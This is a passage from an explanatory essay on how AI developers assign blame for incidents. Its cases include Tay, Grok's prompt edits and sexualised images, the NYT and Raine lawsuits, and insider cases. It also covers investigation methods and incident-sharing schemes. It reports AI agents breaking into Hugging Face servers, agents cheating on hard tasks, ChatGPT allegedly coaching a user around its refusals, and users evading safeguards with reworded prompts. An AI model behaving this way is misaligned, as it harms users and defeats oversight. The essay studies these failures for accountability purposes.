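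There probably was such an attack. Statt's *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot* reports that people generally believed users of the message board 4chan were behind it. Lee did not explain how the attack worked, but PCWorld notes that many people suspected the attackers simply asked Tay to "repeat after me".

If that is right, the vulnerability was almost the product itself, because Microsoft had chosen to let strangers shape what the bot would say in public. Tay's website promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. Lee conceded part of Microsoft's role when he took full responsibility for not foreseeing the abuse, so his statement was fairer than its most quoted phrase.

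Microsoft planned to bring Tay back once it had fixed the vulnerability. A week later it accidentally put the bot back online, Tay misbehaved again, and the company withdrew it for good. Its next English-language chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion. Microsoft apparently concluded that the design was also at fault, since blocking the attackers would have been much easier.

### Grok and the people who changed its instructions

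Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers users publicly on his social network, X. In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed a new hire from OpenAI who, he said, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture and had made the change without asking anyone. xAI removed the instruction.

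Babuschkin may well have been right about who made the edit, but his explanation also means that a newcomer, acting alone, could rewrite a public chatbot's instructions. Requiring a second person to review the change would have been a better safeguard than relying on the newcomer to understand company culture.

In another incident three months later, on 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one that began when a baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI blamed "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning. xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

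xAI said the change had circumvented its review process but did not say who was responsible, according to Neowin. Nor did it say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observes. Without a motive or a record of the edit, outsiders can't tell a saboteur from an employee who thought that somebody senior wanted the change. It's also unclear how much the explanation covers. Grok had questioned the Holocaust death toll in the same week, and The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI did not clarify whether the modification had caused that as well.

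Gonzales lists three remedies, all aimed at xAI's process: publishing Grok's prompts, reviewing changes more strictly and monitoring the bot around the clock. These measures are sensible regardless of who made the edit. Two unreviewed changes in three months are stronger evidence about xAI's controls than about either employee.

In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Musk said that it had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please and be manipulated. On 12 July, xAI blamed its own update. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that the update, made on the night of 7 July, had brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. According to Dataconomy, one told Grok to "tell it like it is", and another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering.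 The second instruction would make Grok sound extremist when it answered an extremist post.

Musk's and xAI's accounts are therefore compatible, since users wrote the extremist posts and xAI's instructions led Grok to echo them, but they imply different repairs. xAI removed the old code and rebuilt the system, which would make little sense if manipulative users were the main problem. Even so, its statement thanked people for helping to identify "the abuse of @grok functionality", as quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025).

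This was xAI's most useful explanation. The company said it had found the responsible lines by ablating the instructions, but it did not publish the results. Another instruction may have contributed. A weekend update had told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed that instruction on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the changes appeared to have encouraged toxic output (Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025)). xAI's May remedies had evidently not stopped old instructions from returning through another piece of code.

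### Sexualised images on request

In late December 2025, users began asking Grok to alter photos of real women and children to show them undressed or in bikinis. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) estimates that Grok created and publicly shared at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) gives a broader estimate of about 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, or roughly 170 a minute, including 23,000 that probably depicted minors.

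Zeale reports that on 3 January Musk warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploads it. On 14 January he added that Grok makes images only when users ask, and that "adversarial hacking" of its prompts might sometimes produce something unexpected, which the company would fix as a bug. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that a post from Grok's account had meanwhile admitted "lapses in safeguards". The chatbot's automatic replies also appear on that account, but Zeale attributes the admission to xAI.

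The wording of the requests contradicts the idea of hacking. AI Forensics, a European non-profit, analysed 50,000 requests from the last week of December and found many plain words such as "put", "remove" and "bikini", according to KEYT. Musk's description fits a later stage better. After xAI introduced new safeguards, some users got round them with indirect wording, according to Zeale, which cites Rolling Stone and the detection company Copyleaks.

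Early responses from regulators and ministers don't settle the cause, because they aren't findings. Fortune (2026) reported that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, said it had made "urgent contact" with X and xAI to learn what steps they had taken. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The UK's technology secretary called the images "absolutely appalling".

xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then stopped Grok's account there from editing real people into revealing clothing, whoever asked. Musk was right that users bear responsibility for what they requested. By the two tests for mixed causes, though, the incident needed both the users and a feature that would do as they asked, and only xAI could change the feature.

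### Did the New York Times "hack" ChatGPT?

OpenAI has also blamed users in court. The New York Times sued it for copyright infringement in December 2023 and included an exhibit of ChatGPT answers that reproduced articles almost word for word. In January 2024 OpenAI called such copying a "rare bug" and said that the Times might have "intentionally manipulated prompts", according to Fortune (2024). In February it went further, telling the court that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts, as quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024).

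OpenAI claimed that the New York Times had "hacked" ChatGPT, but did not accuse it of breaking any anti-hacking law (Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024)). The newspaper replied that it had only used the product to look for evidence. It said the opening words or sentences of an article were enough to make ChatGPT produce the rest (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024)).

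Both sides could be right about the facts they stress. An answer may be very rare in normal use and still be easy to get by typing the first lines of the right article. OpenAI had described the cause as a bug it was committed to addressing. By that description, the Times had found a latent design flaw, as an outside security tester might.

The hacking claim helped the publishers obtain evidence. They argued that they needed users' chats to rebut it, according to Malay Mail (2025). Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, finding them relevant to the alleged manipulation as well as to infringement (The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*). District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. In March 2026, two years after telling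 the court how the Times had made the exhibit, OpenAI was still asking for the prompts behind it (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT’s Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026)).

OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (September 2026) reports that its expert found 24 verbatim copies of the publishers' text in the 20 million chats. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts found even lower rates. OpenAI's expert also questioned OpenAI's models on 710 randomly chosen articles and found no verbatim copying in more than 68,000 answers. He then used over 9,400 prompts designed to force copying from 19 works and obtained 2.3 percent of their content on average.

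These are one party's figures, but they support the claim that copying is rare. They don't show that the Times hacked anything. A rare fault can still occur many times in a popular product, since 24 in 20 million would be about 1,200 in a billion conversations. OpenAI later added a filter to block such copying, so the rate depends on when the chats took place. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million outputs from before the filter (Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026)).

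The publishers also dispute the sample. In July 2026 they asked the court to sanction OpenAI for allegedly deleting chats and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). They say OpenAI already had a database of about 78 million anonymised chats before the lawsuit and used it to gauge infringement (Сизов (2026), *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). If so, OpenAI could have compared the exhibit with ordinary use before it accused anyone of hacking. The company denies violating the order to preserve evidence or misrepresenting its search tools. The sanctions could bar it from relying on the sample (Moreno (2026), *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

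The court has not decided who is right. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed some claims but let key ones proceed (IPWatchdog, *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive*, 2025). In August 2026 the court refused to let the Times and the Daily News amend their claims that Microsoft had contributed to infringement (Lidgett, *NYT, Daily News Blocked From Recasting Some AI Claims*, 2026). Both sides' requests for judgment without a trial were still pending on 2 November (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*, 2026). CNA's *NYT alleges Microsoft, OpenAI knew using news content was theft* reports that no ruling is expected until 2027.

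Even that ruling may leave the accusation unresolved, because the publishers' request covers only the use of articles for training (PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026)). OpenAI now uses a milder term for the newspaper's prompting, calling it "a clear misuse of our products" (OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*).

### The misuse defence in the Raine case

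Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. In its November answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied responsibility and argued that any harm resulted at least partly from his "misuse" and "unforeseeable" use of the product.

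OpenAI pointed out that its terms require parental consent for users under 18 and forbid users from bypassing its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had been at risk long before he used it. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming the boy for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to act. According to the parents' complaint, the chatbot had suggested how he could avoid its refusals.

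The repeated referrals are evidence that some safeguards worked, if the full transcripts confirm them. But security teams call something misuse only when the system itself was working, and on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It's also hard to call a distressed teenager's use unforeseeable when the company had trained the model to respond to people in distress. OpenAI's answer is a legal pleading, in which defendants usually list every defence they might need, so it may not reflect what the company's engineers thought.

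OpenAI then introduced parental controls in September 2025 and began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer before answering.

### Four tests for a claim of blame

Some companies correctly blame attackers or saboteurs, as AWS did over Amazon Q. Early statements can be honest mistakes, like Hugging Face's first guess about who had sent the agents. Musk also commented on Grok's July posts before xAI had finished its investigation.

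Four questions help to judge such a claim:

1. Could ordinary users reproduce the behaviour? If plain requests are enough, removing the attackers won't solve the problem.
2. Do logs or an outside review support the claim? The company usually holds the logs, so its word alone is weak evidence.
3. Could one person make the change unreviewed? If so, the next careless or malicious employee could do the same. Whether to punish this one is a separate matter for just culture.
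4. Does the fix target a person or the system? Engineers tend to repair what they believe is broken.

| Claim | Ordinary users? | Logs or outside review? | One person, unreviewed? | Target of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay: coordinated attack | Probably | Press reports support an attack; no published logs | Not at issue | System |
| Grok, February 2025: new employee | Yes, while the instruction was live | Users confirmed the instruction, not its author | Yes | The instruction |
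| Grok, May 2025: unauthorised change | Yes, even by accident | xAI's word only | Probably, by getting round review | System |
| Grok, July 2025: manipulation by users | Probably, by posting extremist views | xAI's own inquiry points to its update | Unknown | System |
| Grok, January 2026: adversarial prompts | Yes, in plain words | A sample of requests contradicts it | Not at issue | System |
| New York Times: hacking | Disputed, and rare in practice | Chats support rarity, not hacking | Not at issue | System |
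| Raine: misuse | Disputed | The parties draw opposite conclusions from the chats | Not at issue | System |

The last column is the easiest to fill in but needs some caution. A company may strengthen its system as a precaution even when it correctly believes an attacker was the main cause. US courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, partly because companies might otherwise put off repairs. An investigator who wants to prevent the next incident has no such reason to ignore the repair, but should ask what the company rejected as well as what it changed.

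The table can't show how often companies wrongly blame others, because its seven cases are notorious, some because the explanation looked doubtful from the start. When a company correctly blames an intruder and locks them out, few people write about it. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to collect a company's public attributions before knowing how each one turned out, then check them all against the same kind of evidence.

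## When should a developer treat its own staff as suspects?

xAI blamed a new employee for one change to Grok's instructions and an unauthorised edit for another, and both explanations may be true. Some employees do sabotage or steal from their employers. But most people who cause an incident at work have made a mistake, and if a company treats them as suspects, their colleagues will probably be slower to report the next one.

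Insider threat is the risk that someone with authorised access harms the organisation, deliberately or through carelessness. An insider-threat investigation differs from a just-culture review at almost every step.

| | Insider-threat inquiry | Just-culture review |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about it | A few investigators, lawyers and senior managers | The whole team, usually within a day or so |
| Talking to the employee | Late, once investigators have secured the evidence | Early, because the employee knows most about what happened |
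| Access | Investigators restrict or quietly watch one person's access | The company removes a risky permission from everyone who has it |
| Evidence | Records that would support a dismissal or prosecution | Anything that explains how the event became possible |
| Outcome | Dismissal, prosecution or clearing the employee | Changes to the system, with punishment only for recklessness or intent |

The hardest choice is when to talk to the employee. An early conversation lets an honest engineer clear up what might be a simple mistake, but it also warns a thief, who can then destroy evidence.

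### How just culture sorts an unsafe act

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, rejects both punishing every error and forgiving everything, since staff would not take an amnesty for sabotage seriously. He proposes a sequence of questions, which investigators ask separately about each unsafe act:

1. Did the person intend the act, and also its consequences? If both, it may be sabotage, which is probably a matter for the courts.
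2. Had the person taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? A medical reason lessens the blame.
3. Did the person knowingly break a safety procedure? This may be reckless if the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Otherwise the organisation shares the fault.
4. Would a comparable colleague have done the same in that situation? If so, the error is probably blameless. If not, investigators check for gaps in training, selection or experience before they consider negligence.
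5. Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? That may call for training, but doesn't make this act more blameworthy.

Question 4 is the substitution test, which Reason takes from Neil Johnston. To apply it to the OpenAI responders who let the ExploitGym run continue on 27 June, an investigator would ask whether other on-call staff with the same information would have stopped the run. Reason suggests, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90 percent or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

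A simpler scheme, usually associated with the aircraft engineer David Marx, distinguishes error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. An error is an unintended slip, and the employer should console the person and improve the system. At-risk behaviour is taking a shortcut without recognising the risk, or while wrongly believing it is justified, and it calls for coaching. Recklessness is consciously ignoring a serious and unjustifiable risk, and it may deserve punishment.

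Dekker (2008), in *Just culture*, objects that such schemes don't settle who is to blame. Someone still has to decide what "reasonable care" was or whether a procedure was workable, so he thinks who makes that decision matters most. His example is a surgeon who faced manslaughter charges in New Zealand after three patients died. A prosecutor could treat the deaths as a crime, but others could blame the hospital for giving the surgeon medical students instead of regular junior staff, or the country for checking foreign surgeons poorly.

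The person who decides whether an employee is culpable may also have something to hide. Dekker warns that a regulator whose oversight was poor might gain from prosecuting an individual. For the same reason, a manager who let engineers change a chatbot without review should not decide whether one of them was reckless. Dekker recommends a safety department outside the normal chain of command and a role for the employee's peers. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), written for Britain's railways, partly addresses the problem by recommending actions for the manager as well as the employee.

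Dekker's objection is strongest for negligence, which depends on a standard that people can dispute. It is weaker for theft or sabotage, because a secret payment or a forged record is evidence of intent no matter who examines it.

The best-known software version of just culture is Google's blameless postmortem, described in *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). Engineers write down what happened, its effects, its causes and the fixes they plan. They assume that everyone involved meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. This assumption encourages candour, but engineers who start from it are unlikely to catch a saboteur.

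### Does protection increase reporting?

The evidence that protecting people who report incidents increases reporting is suggestive, and the best of it comes from aviation. Under the US scheme that NASA runs, pilots who report an inadvertent violation within ten days can avoid a fine or licence suspension. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, a lack of competence or pilots with another violation in the previous five years. According to Reason, the scheme received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. British Airways told its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident, and safety reports more than trebled between 1990 and 1995.

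Neither figure comes with a comparison group. Flying increased and the schemes became better known, so protection may explain only part of the growth.

Evidence of the opposite effect is more direct. Dekker cites a 50 percent fall in incident reports after air traffic controllers were prosecuted over a near miss. In New Zealand, pilots began disabling their cockpit recorders after prosecutors obtained the recording from a fatal 1995 crash. These are individual cases, but the pilots' response is hard to explain without fear of prosecution.

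More reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish workplace study in which a reporting scheme brought more suggestions from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate. In a follow-up, workers also learned how to recognise and interpret critical incidents. Injuries became 56 percent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent. A developer therefore can't rely on reporting alone and also needs someone to understand the reports and act on them.

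### The ByteDance intern and the Google engineer

In 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, for interfering with the training of AI models. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, put the damage at $10 million. ByteDance said online claims of losses on that scale were exaggerated and only a research project was affected. It sued Tian for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology, according to Shine's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m*.

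A court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its larger claim and demand for an apology. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in October 2026, according to *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Tian admits he used a program to stop another intern's work. In an interview quoted in *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒* (杨, 2026), he says he did this about five times in ten days because the other intern kept stopping colleagues' programs and managers did nothing. Former colleagues, three of whom gave their names, allege that the disruption affected two projects and lasted four months.

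Those colleagues say the team spent much of this time unable to tell whether the fault lay in the hardware, data, settings or code. They also say Tian attended the meetings held to find the cause. If so, an open review would have kept the person responsible informed of its progress. On 30 July 2024, a colleague discovered by chance that code on one machine had been altered, and login records then showed that only Tian and the machine's owner had used it. Someone outside the team could have checked such records quietly, without accusing anybody.

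After dismissing Tian, ByteDance still had to find out why an intern could alter other people's training runs unnoticed. TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024) concluded that the case revealed problems with the company's security management, and 凤凰网 made a similar point about permissions and audits. Those weaknesses would also let an honest intern ruin a training run by mistake.

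Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, stole information about the company's AI supercomputers. He uploaded confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, shortly before he left. Prosecutors alleged that he had an intern use his identity badge to make it look as if he was in the office when he was in China.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges, according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026). In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended, during the relevant period, that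 his actions would benefit the Chinese government, as Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison for the thefts. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, and in October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

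A friendly early interview with Ding would have been a mistake because it would have given him time to move the files. The split outcome also shows that investigators may have good evidence of what an employee took but very little of whom the employee meant to help.

### One unreviewed change, two procedures

Suppose a travel company's chatbot starts recommending the same insurer to everyone, including customers whose illnesses the insurer doesn't cover. The records show that an instruction to do this was added from an engineer's account at 11 p.m. without review.

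Before the company forms a view of the engineer, it should remove the instruction and copy the change history, login records and work messages to a place the team can't alter. It should also require a second person to approve all further changes. If the company does this after every incident, nobody has reason to take it as an accusation.

In a just-culture review, a reviewer from outside the engineer's chain of command asks for an explanation the next morning. The engineer says that marketing wanted the insurer featured before a campaign and that reviews take three days. The reviewer finds marketing's message and asks other engineers what they would have done. Several admit that they also skip reviews when in a hurry.

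The *Decision-making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport regulator, distinguishes between reasons for ignoring a procedure. Someone may think that the procedure won't get the job done, that a shortcut is better for the company, or that a shortcut is better for themselves. This engineer's explanation is one of the more innocent ones. The company could coach the engineer, speed up reviews of small changes, and make reviews technically impossible to skip.

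In an insider-threat inquiry, security staff and a lawyer begin investigating without telling the engineer. They check whether somebody else used the login, examine the engineer's other changes and look for undeclared ties to the insurer. They interview the engineer last. This secrecy protects the evidence if the insurer was paying for the change. If it wasn't, the company has spent days or weeks watching an honest employee, and may not yet have asked why reviews take so long.

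The just-culture review is usually the better place to start, because most people who commit unsafe acts mean no harm, and an early conversation does little damage once the records are safe. But investigators should begin quietly if someone may still be stealing data, or if a fault keeps returning after repairs in a way that suggests interference.

The company should move the case to an insider-threat inquiry when it finds evidence that an honest colleague would be unlikely to leave behind. A hidden payment from the insurer, an attempt to erase the change history, or the use of a colleague's login would each be enough. Working late would not be enough, even if malicious changes were three times as likely as honest ones to happen at night. If one unreviewed change in 100 is malicious, a night-time change would then have only about a 3 percent chance of being malicious.

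A criminal case in Beijing shows how such evidence can overturn an innocent explanation. In September 2024, an engineer deleted 89 terabytes of another department's data and said he thought it was no longer needed. Investigators found that he had agreed to run an acquaintance's model on his employer's computers. In a later message, he wrote that he would dare to do it again. The investigators concluded that he had deleted the data to make room for the model. The court sentenced him to five years and ten months, and he lost his appeal, according to Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026).

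He apparently wanted storage space rather than revenge, so investigators should look for a hidden personal motive as well as a wish to do harm. The company also needed to find out why his old login still worked about a month after his department had been told to leave those computers, and why the deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it, since neither his guilt nor his motive explains these failures.

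The company should also set a deadline for an insider-threat inquiry. If investigators have found no evidence by then, the company should end the inquiry, tell the engineer, restore any access it has removed and return the case to the ordinary review.

### Separate investigators and protected testimony

If the same person runs both inquiries, the engineer has good reason to say nothing in either. After a pipeline explosion killed three people in Washington state in 1999, prosecutors opened a criminal investigation while safety investigators were still at work. Several employees invoked their right not to incriminate themselves and, Dekker recounts, refused to answer the safety investigators as well as the police.

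The travel company should therefore keep what the engineer says in the just-culture review out of any disciplinary case. A reviewer who finds signs of a bribe should stop the interviews and refer the case without handing over the notes. The new investigators would have to build their case from the saved records and their own interviews, in which the engineer knows what is at stake. This may occasionally let a guilty employee escape punishment. That seems acceptable if other employees keep reporting their mistakes, though it would be harder to accept after a death.

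The company must explain the limits of this protection before the engineer speaks. It can promise that it won't use the statement, but it can't promise that a court will never demand it. Dekker also notes that protecting reports can keep information from injured patients and their families. The company can reduce that problem by giving customers the review's findings without publishing who said what.

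If a small company has nobody independent enough to run the review, it could bring in an outsider. British Airways used an intermediary even for automatic monitoring. The airline scanned flight recorders for unsafe events, and a union representative discussed serious ones with the crew without telling managers who the crew were. A developer could check its engineers' routine changes in a similar way, and identify an engineer to managers only when there is evidence of intent.

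### Are AI agents insiders?

Some security specialists also call AI agents insiders, because an agent works inside a company's systems with access the company has given it. The comparison helps in choosing controls, because separate logins, limited permissions, protected logs and a second person's approval of dangerous actions make sense for both employees and agents. A company can also monitor an agent much more closely than it could decently monitor an employee, for instance by reading everything the agent writes as it works.

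Comparing an AI agent to a human insider is much less useful for explaining why the agent did something. Investigators of a human insider look for debts, grudges or payments from a rival. An agent has no salary or career, and its behaviour may come from a faulty training reward, an impossible task or instructions that an attacker hid in a document. In the last case, the agent is closer to a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its authority, than to a malicious insider.

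If one copy of a model breaks into a server, the developer has reason to suspect every other copy, because they may do the same in similar conditions, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. With human staff, one engineer taking a bribe is little reason to suspect the engineer at the next desk.

Deterrence and discipline also work differently for AI agents than for employees. An employee may behave better after seeing a colleague dismissed, but shutting down one agent doesn't change the others. A developer can retrain the model, which is a repair rather than a punishment, but has to check that the new training didn't merely teach the model to avoid detection. Amnesty has no obvious equivalent, since an agent has no job to lose by admitting a mistake. The closest may be giving agents credit for reporting that a task is impossible.

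The substitution test, however, works better on agents than on people. Investigators can give the same task, tools and permissions to several other models and run each one many times, instead of imagining what a comparable colleague would have done. If most of the models misbehave, the task or the permissions are probably the cause, although models from different developers may share a weakness. If only the original model misbehaves, its training is the more likely cause.

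Calling the agent an insider can also obscure human decisions, just as saying an AI "went rogue" can. The people who chose the agent's task and gave it access should get their own just-culture review.

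## Who should be told about an incident, and how much?

If the travel company finds that its engineers skip reviews because reviews take three days, other companies could learn from that. Developers could also learn from each other's faulty training rewards. Security teams already have labels, membership bodies and legal protection for warning each other, but these were designed for news about attackers and often don't suit a report of an AI malfunction.

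### What the Traffic Light Protocol permits

The Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) is a set of labels for how widely a recipient may share security information. FIRST, an international association of response teams, maintains the labels and introduced version 2.0 in 2022. The sender chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share the information more widely than it allows must ask the sender first.

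| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals the sender gave it to, such as the people at a meeting |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

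TLP 2.0 defines the audiences for its labels in cybersecurity terms, which causes problems when there was no attack. A "client" is someone who receives cybersecurity services from the organisation. A clinic's patients don't receive such services, so if the chatbot's supplier marks its warning AMBER, the clinic could not pass it on to patients under a strict reading. "Community" means the cybersecurity community unless the sender defines it otherwise, so a GREEN report about a training reward could reach thousands of security staff without reaching any of the researchers who design rewards.

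A sender can solve both problems by naming the intended audience next to the label. The sender should also add a date for reviewing the label, because a TLP label such as RED stays in force until the sender changes it.

### How an ISAC works, and why members hold back

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is an organization through which member firms in one sector share information about threats. For example, when a member reports an address that an intruder used, the ISAC's analysts check the report, remove the member's name if necessary, and send the report to the other members, who search their own networks for the address.

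The C2 ISAC, described in ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group*, is a recent nonprofit information-sharing group for US communications companies. Its board is made up of the security chiefs of its eight founding companies. They are the right people to tell about an intruder, but a report on why a model flatters its users would probably have to go to someone else in each company.

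Members also have a reason to read others' reports without writing their own. Suppose eleven firms each have one incident to report. A firm that writes a report loses 5 in staff time and embarrassment, and each of the other ten firms gains 2 from reading it. If every firm reports, each gains 20 and loses 5, for a net gain of 15. A firm that stays silent while the others report keeps the full 20, so each firm does better by staying silent. But if they all stay silent, each gains 0 instead of 15.

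In the economic model in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003), sharing security information lets firms reach the same level of security for less money, but without some further incentive each firm tries to free-ride. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005) used different assumptions in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* and reached a more hopeful result. In their model, sharing encourages firms to invest more in security and is most valuable in highly competitive industries.

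There is less evidence from real sharing groups. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman et al., 2022) studied a volunteer coalition of more than 4,000 people who collected information about threats that exploited the COVID-19 pandemic. Existing detection systems had already flagged 58.4 percent of the malicious web domains on the coalition's list when it listed them, but only 25.1 percent of the pandemic-related ones, which made those more useful. But the coalition's automatic quality check, which relied on existing scanners, kept many submissions from volunteers off the list. An exchange for AI failures could make the same mistake if it accepted only failures that resemble known attacks.

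### The planned AI-ISAC and its neighbours

President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. It would share "AI-security threat information and intelligence" across critical infrastructure. In February 2026, a CISA official said a draft memo was going through the government and there was no timeline, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

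By mid-November 2026 there was still no public sign that the ISAC had launched. The Commerce Department's AI centre, one of three bodies the plan had named to set it up, had a new name and no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). CISA, which was also involved, was missing from the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that without CISA the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators.

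CISA has another channel, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which published an AI playbook in January 2025. Companies can voluntarily report an incident by filling in a checklist about what they saw and marking how widely the information may be shared. CISA analyses the report, can remove details that identify the company, and shares the result with other partners. In a serious case, it brings the affected organisations together to plan a response. But the playbook's definition of an incident would not cover a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions.

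The government also launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July 2026. It checks software vulnerabilities discovered by AI, removes duplicates and coordinates repairs, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. One aim is to keep teams from duplicating work on the same flaw, according to Gold (2026) in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*. This works for flaws somebody can patch, but when an agent uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish, as Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs points out in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

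AI developers also share information among themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its members, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to do so. Its slides for NIST list three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities and weaknesses, meaning exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality
- threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them
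- capabilities of concern, such as helping to make biological weapons.

Spontaneous failures are not on the list. A developer could report some of them as weaknesses, because "intended functionality" is a broad phrase, but only if the flaw is exploitable. An agent's habit of cheating on hard tasks is a tendency rather than a capability. The Forum could remove the doubt by adding a category for unprovoked harmful behaviour.

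### Does the law protect a malfunction report?

Companies that share security information worry that a regulator, a competitor or a plaintiff will use it against them. In the US, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that worry by limiting liability for sharing and exempting the information from public records requests, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through September 2026*. It also gives some protection from antitrust law and restricts how regulators can use what companies share, according to Mondaq's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*. The antitrust protection matters to AI developers because they compete with one another.

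The Act protects only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". An indicator is information needed to describe or identify things such as malicious reconnaissance, a method of defeating a security control, or a security vulnerability. A vulnerability is any attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, so information about one can qualify even if nobody has attacked.

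Some malfunction reports would therefore probably qualify. The clinic's software fault could defeat the login that keeps patients' records apart, so it seems to count as a vulnerability. The addresses OpenAI's agents used against Hugging Face seem to be ordinary indicators, since the Act doesn't require the intruder to be human. A report on the flattering GPT-4o update almost certainly wouldn't qualify, because flattery doesn't defeat a security control.

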